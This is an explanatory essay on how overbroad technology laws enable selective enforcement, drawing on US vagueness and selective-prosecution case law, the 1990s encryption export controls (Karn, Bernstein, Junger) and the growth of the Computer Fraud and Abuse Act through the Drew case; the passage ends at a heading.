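# Overbroad definitions in technology law and the selective enforcement of AI rules

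## How a broad definition gives officials a choice of targets

An overbroad statutory definition covers much conduct beyond the harm the legislature had in mind. Technology statutes are prone to this problem because legislators have to describe tools and uses that keep changing after the vote. In the United States, it has arisen with the 1990s export rules that treated encryption software as a munition, with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on computer crime, and, since 2021, with bills on artificial intelligence. Critics usually complain that such laws burden harmless people. A separate complaint is that they allow selective enforcement, which means applying a law to some of those it covers and not to others, on grounds the law does not state. When officials use selective enforcement to punish or pressure a target for its views, politics or bargaining position,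 it is commonly called weaponization.

When a legislature defines an offence broadly, the definition covers a great many people, most of whom do nothing the legislature was worried about. Investigators and prosecutors have the staff and money for only a small number of cases, so they must choose whom to pursue. They can't base that choice on the statute, since everyone within the definition is equally an offender. Instead, they may consider the seriousness of the harm, their office's priorities for the year, a competitor's complaint, a newspaper story, or their dislike of the person. Several of these are good reasons. But the charge sheet lists only the elements of the offence, which the defendant has usually committed, so an outsider cannot tell from it why prosecutors chose that defendant.

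In *United States v. Reese* (1876), the Supreme Court warned against letting a legislature "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to decide whom to hold. In practice, prosecutors and agencies make most of those decisions, earlier and less publicly than a court would.

### A worked example

Suppose a law covers 1,000,000 people and prosecutors charge 100 of them. Critics of the government make up 1% of those covered, or 10,000 people, and prosecutors charge critics at ten times the rate of everyone else. Call the rate for everyone else *r*. Then 990,000*r* + 10,000 × 10*r* = 100, so *r* is about 1 in 10,900 and a critic's risk is about 1 in 1,090. About 9 of the 100 defendants are critics, compared with 1 if prosecutors charged everyone at the same rate.

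Selective enforcement of this kind is hard to prove from the outside. Officials can point to the 91 defendants who are not critics, and all nine critics broke the law as written. About eight of the nine would have escaped prosecution had prosecutors treated them like everybody else, but nobody can say which eight. If critics were 1% of the covered population, chance alone would put nine or more of them among 100 defendants only about once in a million times. But nobody knows that share, because there is no list of the million people inside the definition or of the critics among them. An official can also always answer that the critics' offences were more serious or easier to notice.

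Now suppose a law covers 120 people and prosecutors charge 100 of them. Under a neutral prosecutor, each person has an 83% chance of being charged. Even the most hostile prosecutor can raise a critic's chance only to 100%, so a tenfold preference is impossible. The 20 people who weren't charged are also few enough that a defendant can ask about each by name. An official could still spare 20 friends, but that favouritism would be fairly easy to see.

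If critics are a share *c* of those covered and officials charge them at *k* times the rate of others, critics make up *kc* / (*kc* + 1 − *c*) of the defendants. For a given *c* and *k*, this share is the same whatever the size of the covered group. A broad definition therefore creates no bias by itself, but it lets officials make *k* large and removes the comparison needed to measure it.

Some AI laws keep the covered group small by setting a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a law applies only to models whose training took more than a stated number of operations, for example 10^26.

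### Too wide, too vague, or aimed at speech

Lawyers and lobbyists often call a statute "vague and overbroad." The phrase can cover three separate defects, which American courts treat very differently.

The Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) clearly shows the difference between vagueness and overbreadth. An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop called Flipside sued before the village had enforced the rule against anyone. Flipside argued, among other things, that the ordinance could reach innocent uses of ordinary goods. The justices replied that the shop was confusing the two doctrines. In a footnote, they supposed that a state court had read the ordinance to forbid the sale of all pipes. A seller of corncob pipes could not then call the law vague, because he would know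 it covered his pipes. He could object only that the village had never intended to cover them.

A retailer of smoking accessories who objects that a definition is clear but too broad has almost no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held that the retailer's interest in selling these goods is entitled only to "minimal due process protection", and that regulating goods with both lawful and unlawful uses is not an irrational way to discourage drug use.

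A law is too vague to satisfy due process if it gives no fair notice of what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts strike down a law for First Amendment overbreadth only if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate scope. An overbreadth challenger can rely on the rights of people who are not in court, but the doctrine does not apply to commercial speech. Vagueness and overbreadth overlap somewhat. People who are unsure what a law covers avoid speech it might reach, so a court measuring how much speech the law reaches counts the doubtful cases too.

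The law in the worked example might have neither problem, since it could cover its million people in clear language without forbidding any speech.

### Vagueness and lenity

California police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years under a statute against loitering. Prosecutors charged him twice and convicted him once. The statute punished anyone who loitered or wandered without apparent reason and failed to show an officer, on request, what the state courts called "credible and reliable" identification. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). It held that a penal law must define the offence so that ordinary people can understand it and so that it "does not encourage arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". The Court called the second requirement more important and said the legislature must set at least "minimal guidelines" for the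 police. California's lawyers had conceded at argument that one officer might accept a name and address from a jogger without identification, while another might question the same jogger about the route.

*Kolender* is directly relevant to selective enforcement because it deals with an officer's freedom to choose targets. Sixteen years later, in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a loitering ordinance, and the justices expressly objected to its "broad sweep" over harmless behaviour. This is about as close as vagueness doctrine comes to limiting a law's breadth.

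Courts apply a weaker vagueness test to business regulation because, under *Hoffman Estates*, economic rules tend to have a narrower subject, and companies can be expected to read the law and ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more imprecision where the penalties are civil, and where the law has a mens rea requirement, so that it punishes only people with a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these distinctions "blunt categorizations". They matter a good deal for AI because a safety duty imposed on a company and enforced by a civil fine gets the more lenient treatment under nearly all of them, unless it touches speech.

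Flipside lost because it had to show that the ordinance was vague in all its applications, and it clearly sold some of the listed goods. Its argument about discriminatory enforcement also failed, even though village officials had given confused testimony about what the ordinance covered and had relied heavily on the "judgment" of police officers. The justices acknowledged a real risk of discrimination but found it too speculative to invalidate the ordinance before any enforcement, and they expected the village to narrow the rule by regulation. A company that sues this early has no evidence of discrimination, but waiting may not help, because a company whose own conduct falls clearly within the law generally cannot complain that the law is unclear for others. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court rejected the idea that one clear application is always enough to uphold a vague criminal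 statute, which helps defendants facing prison more than firms facing fines.

Courts use the rule of lenity to interpret criminal statutes, not to decide whether they are valid. If a statute is still ambiguous after a court has applied the ordinary tools of interpretation, the court adopts the reading that favours the defendant. Few defendants benefit, because judges usually find the meaning clear before they reach that stage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), for example, the Supreme Court narrowed the computer crime statute by relying on its text and found no need for lenity. The rule also does not help defendants when a definition is broad but clearly worded, because there is no ambiguity to resolve.

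### Selective prosecution

A defendant can challenge how officials chose whom to act against, rather than the statute itself. The leading case in which this succeeded is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. The authorities refused permits to 200 Chinese applicants but granted them to 80 non-Chinese applicants whose buildings were in similar condition. About twenty years later, in *Ah Sin v. Wittman*, a Chinese defendant complained that the same city enforced a gambling ordinance only against Chinese people. He lost because he had not alleged that non-Chinese people were also breaking it. The cases differ largely because police, unlike a permit office that records both refusals and approvals, keep no record of the gamblers they ignore.

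Under *Wayte v. United States* (1985), a person claiming selective enforcement must show that the enforcement policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. That purpose can be racial, but it can also be to punish someone for exercising a constitutional right, so a government critic could in principle bring a claim.

Most claims fail before they reach that test, when defendants seek the government's documents. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles said that federal prosecutors had picked them because they were black. They asked for the government's files and offered a list from the public defender's office showing that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases it had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused the request because the list identified no one of another race who could have faced the same charge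 but did not. To get discovery, a defendant needs "some evidence" of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory purpose. Evidence of effect must include a credible showing that prosecutors treated similarly situated people differently. The Court applied the same rule in *United States v. Bass* (2002), reversing a discovery order in a death penalty case.

Evidence of whom the government chose not to pursue is mostly in the government's files, and a defendant needs some of that evidence before a court will order the government to disclose the rest. In *Armstrong*, the Supreme Court did not think this burden too heavy. It suggested that the defendants could have looked for people of other races whom California had prosecuted and whom federal agents knew about but left alone. It also had a reasonable basis for caution, since discovery diverts prosecutors and can expose their strategy. Still,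 the defendants' list included only people who had been charged, and in the worked example, too, outsiders see only those who are charged. The Court did not decide whether a defendant needs comparators when prosecutors have openly admitted a discriminatory purpose.

### Retaliation and coercion

Someone who believes that officials acted against him because of what he said can also sue them under the First Amendment. He must ordinarily show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the action, and the officials may then show that they would have done the same anyway. Arrests are harder to challenge because, under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the claimant must also prove that the officers lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that he had committed an offence. A broad statute strengthens the officers' defence by making probable cause easier to establish.

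*Nieves* has an exception for offences that officers see constantly and rarely act on. A vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking, for example, needs objective evidence that officers had not arrested similar people who had kept quiet. The Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made that evidence easier to supply. Sylvia Gonzalez, a newly elected councillor in a small Texas town, had helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. The petition turned up in her binder after a meeting, and she was jailed for an evening under a statute against removing government records. Her lawyers reviewed a decade of county data and found 215 felony indictments under the statute, typically for fake identity documents, and none for conduct like hers. The appeals court had required examples of specific people who had mishandled a petition and not been arrested. The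 justices held that this requirement was too strict, and that a survey showing nobody had been charged for such conduct was a permissible kind of evidence.

It is unclear how much such a survey proves because, as Justice Alito pointed out in his concurrence, any arrest is the first of its kind if described narrowly enough. He also cited surveillance video that showed Gonzalez taking the petition from the mayor's papers. No court issued a final ruling on her claim. The town settled in October 2025 for $500,000 and a training programme on retaliation, according to Wilson (2025), writing for the Institute for Justice, which represented her.

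Priscilla Villarreal, who reports on the police of Laredo, Texas, on Facebook, seems to have had a stronger case but won nothing. By her account, which the courts had to assume was true at that stage, she texted an officer to confirm two facts she already had, and the officer answered. Six months later the police arrested her under a law against seeking non-public information from a public servant with intent to obtain a benefit. The alleged benefit was popularity on Facebook. Sotomayor (2026) recounts in *Villarreal v. Alaniz* that the county had no documented arrest under that law in the 23 years since its enactment. A state judge found the law unconstitutionally vague and freed Villarreal, and the county did not appeal.

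Her suit for damages failed on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The Fifth Circuit (2025) relied on an earlier Supreme Court statement that the justices had never recognised a right against a retaliatory arrest supported by probable cause. The justices declined to hear her appeal in March 2026, the Associated Press reported. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that officials could now arrest a critic under a dubious statute, decline to appeal when a trial judge ruled against the statute, and then cite it as their defence.

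Regulators can also reach a speaker through the companies that serve it. In the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and discussed technical infractions that were common across a whole line of insurance. She allegedly offered to focus enforcement on the underwriters that served the NRA, and ignore others writing similar policies, if Lloyd's cut its ties with gun groups. The alleged offer is a clear example of a regulator choosing which of many rule-breaking firms to pursue based on a customer's politics. A unanimous court held that the NRA had a claim, even though some of its insurance programmes were in fact illegal. A claimant must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a person could reasonably understand as a threat of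 government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

Vullo nevertheless won. The trial court had already dismissed the selective enforcement claim, holding that she had absolute immunity for enforcement decisions. On remand, the Second Circuit gave her qualified immunity on the remaining claims in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), reasoning that in 2018 no case had clearly established that pressure on third parties' business dealings could violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court refused a further appeal on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Qualified immunity blocks only damages, so it does not stop a company from asking a judge to halt government action, as Anthropic did over its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

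### Who gains from breadth

In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, the criminal law scholar William Stuntz (2001) argued that legislatures have reasons to define crimes broadly, and that the definitions serve mainly to empower prosecutors, "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers". Legislators who vote for a broad offence get credit for acting against something voters dislike, and its excess does them little political harm because they expect prosecutors to leave harmless people alone. Prosecutors also benefit, because a broad offence is easier to prove and several overlapping offences give them more to bargain with when they want a guilty plea. Kyron Huigens, in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, illustrates the point with the example of fraud. If having to prove tangible harm makes it harder to prosecute political misconduct, the legislature removes tangible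 harm from the definition.

Neither side has a reason to narrow the law, so it keeps getting broader. The review essay *De-Democratizing Criminal Law* (2020) ranks Stuntz's article among the most cited in the field. McAdams, in *The Political Economy of Criminal Law and Procedure* (2012), summarises Stuntz's remedy: courts should revive or expand constitutional doctrines and take back some of the prosecutors' power. The cases above suggest how willing courts have been to do this.

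Stuntz was writing about crime, and his account may apply only partly to technology. Software and AI companies, unlike people who fear prosecution for street crime, have large lobbies that can fight a broad definition before it becomes law. This gives less protection to the students, hobbyists and small developers whom a careless definition also covers, because they seldom have lobbyists.

Discretion has a serious defense, because no legislature can foresee every case and someone must decide which violations deserve attention. Most of those decisions are merciful. In the jaywalking example, officers let nearly all jaywalkers go, and few people would want them to do otherwise. The district attorney who dropped the charge against Gonzalez was also using discretion. Enforcing the law against all one million people in the worked example would do far more damage than enforcing it against 100.

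The answer is right about discretion but weaker as a defence of breadth. In the example, the 999,900 people whom prosecutors spare still depend on the prosecutors' goodwill, so a critic among them has reason to keep quiet. In *Kolender*, the Supreme Court left room for police judgment but required California to set a standard to guide it. An agency that publishes its enforcement criteria can still spare harmless people, and defendants can compare their own cases with those criteria.

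## Encryption as a munition: US export rules, 1991 to 2000

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government controlled its export under the Arms Export Control Act, the same law that covered weapons. The act let the president designate "defense articles" and restrict their export. The State Department listed these articles in its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and exporting one without a licence from the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls was a felony.

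The list described its contents in general terms, as District Judge Charles Richey (1996) noted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. It had entries for tanks, half-tracks, body armour and radar systems, and for cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", with exceptions for cash machines and some mass-market products.

The surrounding definitions, which District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel (1996) set out in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, extended this entry well beyond shipments of finished products. "Software" included algorithms, so the entry could cover a method as well as a working program. "Export" of a defense article meant sending it out of the country "in any manner", which could include posting it online. "Technical data" meant information needed to design, build or operate a defense article, and a person exported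 it by disclosing it to a foreigner, even orally and even inside the United States. A lecturer could therefore export technical data by explaining it to a class that included a foreign student. The exemptions for published information, fundamental research and principles commonly taught in universities applied only to technical data, not to code that the office classed as a defense article.

The government wanted to protect its ability to read foreign communications. In their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce explained that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign signals to learn the plans of hostile governments and groups, and that strong encryption could hide those plans. Licensing let officials ask where a product was going and for what purpose. No judge in the cases below found this reason a pretext.

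### Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting messages on an ordinary computer. It appeared on the internet in June 1991, and Zimmermann said other people had put it there. Federal prosecutors began investigating him in 1993 and closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone over the posting. The US attorney did not say why he had dropped the case. A conviction would have meant 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*.

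Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, complained that the government had still not said whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it. William Keane, one of the prosecutors, left the question open. "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. McCullagh (1996) circulated the remark in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*.

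### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part of the book is printed source code for encryption algorithms. Source code is the program text a programmer writes, which a program called a compiler translates into the binary instructions a computer runs. The department replied in 18 days that the book was outside its jurisdiction.

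Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code. This time the office took 63 days and classified it as a defense article. His first appeal took about four months and his second more than six, and both failed. The department was supposed to answer such requests in 15 days and appeals in 30, according to Karn's own history of the dispute, *The Applied Cryptography Case*.

Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification of defense articles, including both the wording of the list and the decision on Karn's disk. The bar did not extend to constitutional claims, so Richey considered the First Amendment. He assumed that source code was speech but found that the government was restricting it for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed. Such a restriction is valid if it serves a substantial interest and burdens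 speech no more than necessary.

Karn objected that the same algorithms were already available abroad. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he would not examine. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that encrypting with code from the book took more time and effort. At one stage Karn's lawyers argued that the department had let at least one other applicant export digital code for some of the same algorithms. This was the closest any of these cases came to a claim of selective enforcement, but no court ruled for Karn on it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, without deciding the constitutional questions.

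### Bernstein and Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised Snuffle, an encryption method that relied on a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output that nobody can use to recover the input. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd because a programmer could easily build encryption out of a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999).

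On June 30, 1992, Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the code and an academic paper describing it. In August the department answered that Snuffle was a defense article. It was unclear whether this included the paper, so in July 1993 he submitted five items separately: the paper, the encryption program, the decryption program and two sets of instructions in English. In October the department told him that all five were defense articles. He sued in 1995, and on June 29 of that year, almost three years after his first request, the department said that the paper did not seem to be covered.

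Patel had ruled earlier in 1996 that source code is speech. In December she struck down the licensing of encryption software as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, a licensing scheme for speech must make officials decide within a short, fixed time, provide prompt access to a court, and require the government to go to court to justify a refusal. ITAR had none of these safeguards. Officials could also refuse or revoke a licence whenever they thought it "otherwise advisable", and Patel called the scheme "a paradigm of standardless discretion".

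She did not decide whether the software entry was vague or overbroad, because she had already struck it down as a prior restraint. She ruled on the other terms Bernstein challenged.

| ITAR term | Bernstein's objection | Patel's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Defense article" | It included technical data, which was itself defined by reference to defense articles | Not vague once she deleted the reference to technical data |
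| "Technical data" and "defense service" | The same circularity | Not vague after that correction |
| Exemption for published information | An author might break the law by publishing in the first place | Not vague; the fault lay in the licensing scheme |
| Exemptions for fundamental research and commonly taught principles | Scientists could not tell what these covered | Void for vagueness |
| "Export" | It included publication | Not vague; the overbreadth was real but not substantial |
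| ITAR as a whole | It assumed that all foreigners were terrorists | Not overbroad; the argument was "patently absurd" |

The only terms Patel found too vague to save were the research and teaching exemptions, which the drafters had written to protect scientists. Cryptographers routinely publish algorithms, so their work looked like exempt research, but algorithms were also on the Munitions List. A researcher could find out which rule applied only by asking the office. Striking out the exemptions would normally have widened the rules, but Patel also barred enforcement of the technical data rules where they concerned encryption software.

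Her ruling on "export" shows why First Amendment overbreadth is a poor remedy for a very general law. She had to weigh the speech the definition restricted against everything it legitimately covered, mostly shipments of tanks, missiles and the like. If the same definition had applied only to encryption, she would have had far less legitimate regulation to weigh against the restricted speech.

Patel had serious doubts about the technical data rules too, but an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *United States v. Edler* (1978), bound her. The court had upheld the rules by reading them narrowly. The data had to relate "significantly and directly" to a specific item on the list. The court also added a mens rea requirement that the drafters had left out. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the recipient intended a prohibited use. Between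 1978 and 1984, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote three memoranda concluding that the rules violated the First Amendment when officials applied them to academic and scientific speech.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, a few weeks before Patel's decision, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce issued its rules on December 30. Non-military encryption was no longer classified as a munition, but exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applied.

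One exception let a company export products with keys of up to 56 bits after a single government review, if it also promised to develop products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number that an eavesdropper may have to try. Products that already had key recovery also qualified for an exception after review, as did some mass-market software. The 56-bit limit was precise and easy to check, but the promise gave the government influence over what companies would build next.

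The new rules were in some ways stricter for academics. The Commerce Department generally left publicly available software, fundamental research and teaching materials uncontrolled, but it did not exempt encryption software on these grounds. It also counted posting such software online as an export unless the author took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Printed source code remained exempt, though the department reserved the right to control print that a scanner could easily read. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

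Patel, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, struck down these rules as well in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). The government's lawyers had defended the exception for print by arguing that turning a printed page into working software took skill. They conceded that the rule therefore made encryption harder to get only for less capable foreigners. Patel replied that the people who posed the greater threat were also more likely to make the effort. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and those who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, and it was on hold while the government appealed.

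### The Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Bernstein had challenged the rules on their face, without first applying for a licence. To bring that kind of challenge, he had to show that the rules gave officials substantial power to suppress speech or speakers they disliked and were closely connected to expression.

Fletcher and the rest of the majority readily found that officials had too much discretion. Commerce could refuse a licence if an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard the majority thought "little better than no constraint at all". The government gave assurances that officials would not discriminate, but the majority considered these irrelevant because people who need a licence may censor themselves even if the licensor never abuses the power.

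The harder question was whether source code is expression. The majority drew on an explanation by Harold Abelson, an MIT professor. The square root of X is the number that gives X when multiplied by itself, but this definition doesn't include a way to find that number. An ancient method is to guess a number, average it with X divided by the guess, and repeat with the average as the new guess until the answer is close enough. A short program can state that procedure exactly. The majority concluded that cryptographers use source code to communicate methods, much as mathematicians use equations.

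The government replied that code, unlike an equation, can make a computer do something. The majority answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it, and that the text is also meant for people to read. The point about compiling is rather weak because, as the U.S. Department of State and U.S. Department of Commerce had pointed out in the Karn litigation, compiling can take seconds and some programming languages need no separate compiling step. The majority also argued, more convincingly, that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that nobody would say the government could then license speech because a machine might act on it.

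Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought that most people who export encryption code want to keep messages secret. He thought Bernstein could challenge the rules as they applied to his own work but could not have them struck down for everyone. The majority answered that Bernstein had submitted extensive expert evidence on how cryptographers use source code and that the government had submitted nothing to rebut it.

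The judges disagreed partly because they were considering different groups of people. Cryptographers ordinarily exchange source code to discuss ideas, but this is probably unusual among encryption users as a whole. The majority kept its holding narrow, saying that much software is not expressive and leaving open the status of object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

### The 2000 rule, Junger and the surviving precedent

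The 1999 opinion is no longer a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. After the government changed the regulations, the court returned the case to Patel, as Peter Junger, another challenger, recounts in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

On January 14, 2000, a new rule allowed authors to publish encryption source code online without waiting for a licence, provided they notified the government and supplied a copy or the internet address. Karn let his suit end as moot, writing in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted." Bernstein's lawyers still objected that researchers had to disclose their work to the government. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the revision to a long struggle between the computer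 industry and the government, and reports that industry regarded it as a victory. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure, but no binding appellate decision required the change.

Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website and worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. He never applied for one. A district judge rejected his challenge to the export rules in 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly for its function.

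In April 2000, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. The court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and told the district court to consider first whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the amended version.

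*Junger* is therefore the main appellate precedent from these disputes, but it settles less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Richey had assumed that code was speech and upheld the controls anyway. Patel wrote in 1997 that her ruling did not exempt encryption from all regulation. Her rulings remain useful in arguments against licensing without standards or deadlines, but district court decisions do not bind other courts.

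Bernstein continued his lawsuit after the 2000 rule. In October 2002, according to the press release that McCullagh (2002) forwarded in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*, the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of the regulations. Patel dismissed the suit in 2003, relying on such assurances. In LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, Junger complained that the government regularly made cases moot by disclaiming any intention of enforcing the law as written. The result was good for Bernstein, but the broad text remained in force, and later researchers had to rely on a promise the government had made in his case.

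### Few prosecutions, long delays

Whether the definition was overbroad depends on how one describes the harm it was meant to prevent. If the harm was any spread of encryption that made interception harder, the definition fitted it fairly well. Richey reasonably argued that more exports would put more encryption products within reach of foreign intelligence targets. But the rules also covered an incomplete program that encrypted nothing, and code that any foreign reader could type in from a book. Controlling these did little to help the NSA and considerably damaged academic exchange.

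Prosecution was not the main source of that damage. Zimmermann was investigated but never charged, and Karn, Bernstein and Junger were all plaintiffs. Bernstein's lawyers collected statements from other people affected by the rules, and Fletcher and colleagues mention three: Zimmermann; Junger, who had held back publications; and a man whom officials had found in violation for posting an encryption program. Lawyers trying to show suppression would presumably have mentioned a conviction for publishing code if they had known of one. This evidence does not cover every export case in the decade, but it suggests that such convictions were rare, if there were any.

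The evidence of harm from licensing is much stronger. In a 1996 report for the Defense Department, the National Research Council said that nearly all the industry representatives who testified had complained of unpredictable decisions, long waits and the lack of an independent appeal. They said these problems had inhibited product development. The companies had an interest in looser rules, but the dates in Karn's and Bernstein's files support their testimony.

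A licensing office's discretion differs from a prosecutor's because everyone who wants to obey the law must apply to the office, and officials can hurt an applicant simply by delaying. The office's records might have revealed any discrimination, as a permit office's records did in *Yick Wo*, but exporters could make little use of them while courts could not review licensing decisions.

No court found that export officials had favoured or punished anyone for their views. But companies told the National Research Council that they held back criticism of the rules because it "might result in unfavorable treatment of a future application".

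## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1984 to the present

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes unauthorized use of a computer a crime, and the computer's owner normally decides who is authorized. The law therefore leaves largely to private owners a decision similar to the one a government office made under export licensing, when it decided who could publish encryption code. Congress passed the original version in 1984, soon after the film *WarGames* made teenage hackers famous. A House report compared the conduct the law was meant to cover to "breaking and entering". The first person charged under the law, Phillip Fadriquela, was indicted in 1985 for conduct of that kind. He worked in data processing and broke into federal computers at night, and he later said that he had only been playing, as Mayer recounts in *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016).

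### How the definition grew

The 1984 law protected national security secrets, financial records and government computers. Congress then widened it repeatedly, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Added offences of computer fraud, damage and password trafficking |
| 1994 | Allowed victims to sue |
| 1996 | Introduced the term "protected computer", which included any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and made it an offence to obtain any information from one by an interstate or foreign communication |
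| 2001 | Added computers abroad whose use affects US commerce or communication |
| 2008 | Dropped the requirement of an interstate or foreign communication, and added computers that merely affect interstate commerce |
| 2020 | Added voting systems |

Any computer on the internet is used in interstate communication, so after 1996 nearly every connected device was a protected computer. The Act defines "computer" as almost any high-speed device that processes data, except typewriters, hand-held calculators and similar devices. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that a basic mobile phone qualified. Committee reports had also explained that merely reading information counts as obtaining it. Someone who opens a web page therefore meets every element of the basic offence except the requirement that the access be "without authorization" or exceed authorized access.

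Congress never defined "without authorization", but it did define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Brookings' *Reining in overly broad interpretations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* calls this definition "somewhat circular". The definition equates a lack of authorization with a lack of entitlement, and does not specify whether a password, a contract or an employer's handbook determines what a person is entitled to.

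The basic offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain, obtained information worth more than $5,000, or meant to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation). A private plaintiff must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Judges interpret the same words in civil and criminal cases, so a company that wins a broad reading against a competitor also widens the criminal law.

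### Kerr's vagueness argument

Orin Kerr, a law professor who had worked in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued in *Vagueness Challenges to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2010) that the statute's growth had created a constitutional problem. Once it covered nearly every computer and every kind of information, whether someone had violated it depended almost entirely on the meaning of "authorization", and courts disagreed about what the word meant.

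On the narrowest reading, people lack authorization only if they get past a technical barrier such as a password. On a contract reading, they also lack it if they break a written rule, such as a website's terms of service. A third reading came from a 2006 appeals court decision, which held that a departing employee's authorization had ended when he began acting against his employer's interests, whether or not anyone had told him so.

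Kerr argued that courts should read the statute narrowly because it would otherwise fail both parts of the vagueness test. His point about fair notice works best against the reading based on loyalty, since few employees could say when their loyalty lapsed. It is weaker against the contract reading, because an employee who has signed a rule against personal browsing knows what the rule forbids. There the argument depends mostly on how many people break such rules and how few of them prosecutors would ever charge, which is closer to a complaint about breadth than about vagueness.

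### Drew

Kerr had helped defend Lori Drew, whose prosecution tested the contract reading. Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy, who befriended and then rejected Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbour. Megan killed herself in October 2006. Missouri prosecutors found no state crime to charge.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace was based, charged Drew in 2008 with conspiracy and three felony counts under the CFAA. They said the false profile broke MySpace's terms of service, which made her access unauthorized, and was meant to inflict emotional distress, a tort. The jury rejected the felonies, failed to agree on conspiracy and convicted Drew of misdemeanours, for which a deliberate breach of the terms was enough.

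Judge George Wu threw out those convictions in 2009. He held that the CFAA would be unconstitutionally vague if every conscious breach of a website's terms were a crime. He reasoned that people do not expect to go to jail for breaking a contract, that website owners would in effect be writing criminal law, and that the police would have no guidance in choosing among millions of offenders. Wu pointed out that Megan had broken the terms too, because MySpace required its users to be at least 14.

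People routinely put false details on their profiles, but rarely used them to torment a child. Prosecutors plainly chose Drew because a girl had died, and there is no sign that Drew's opinions played any part. This was still selective enforcement, because the basic offence does not require a death, but it was not weaponization.

### Nosal

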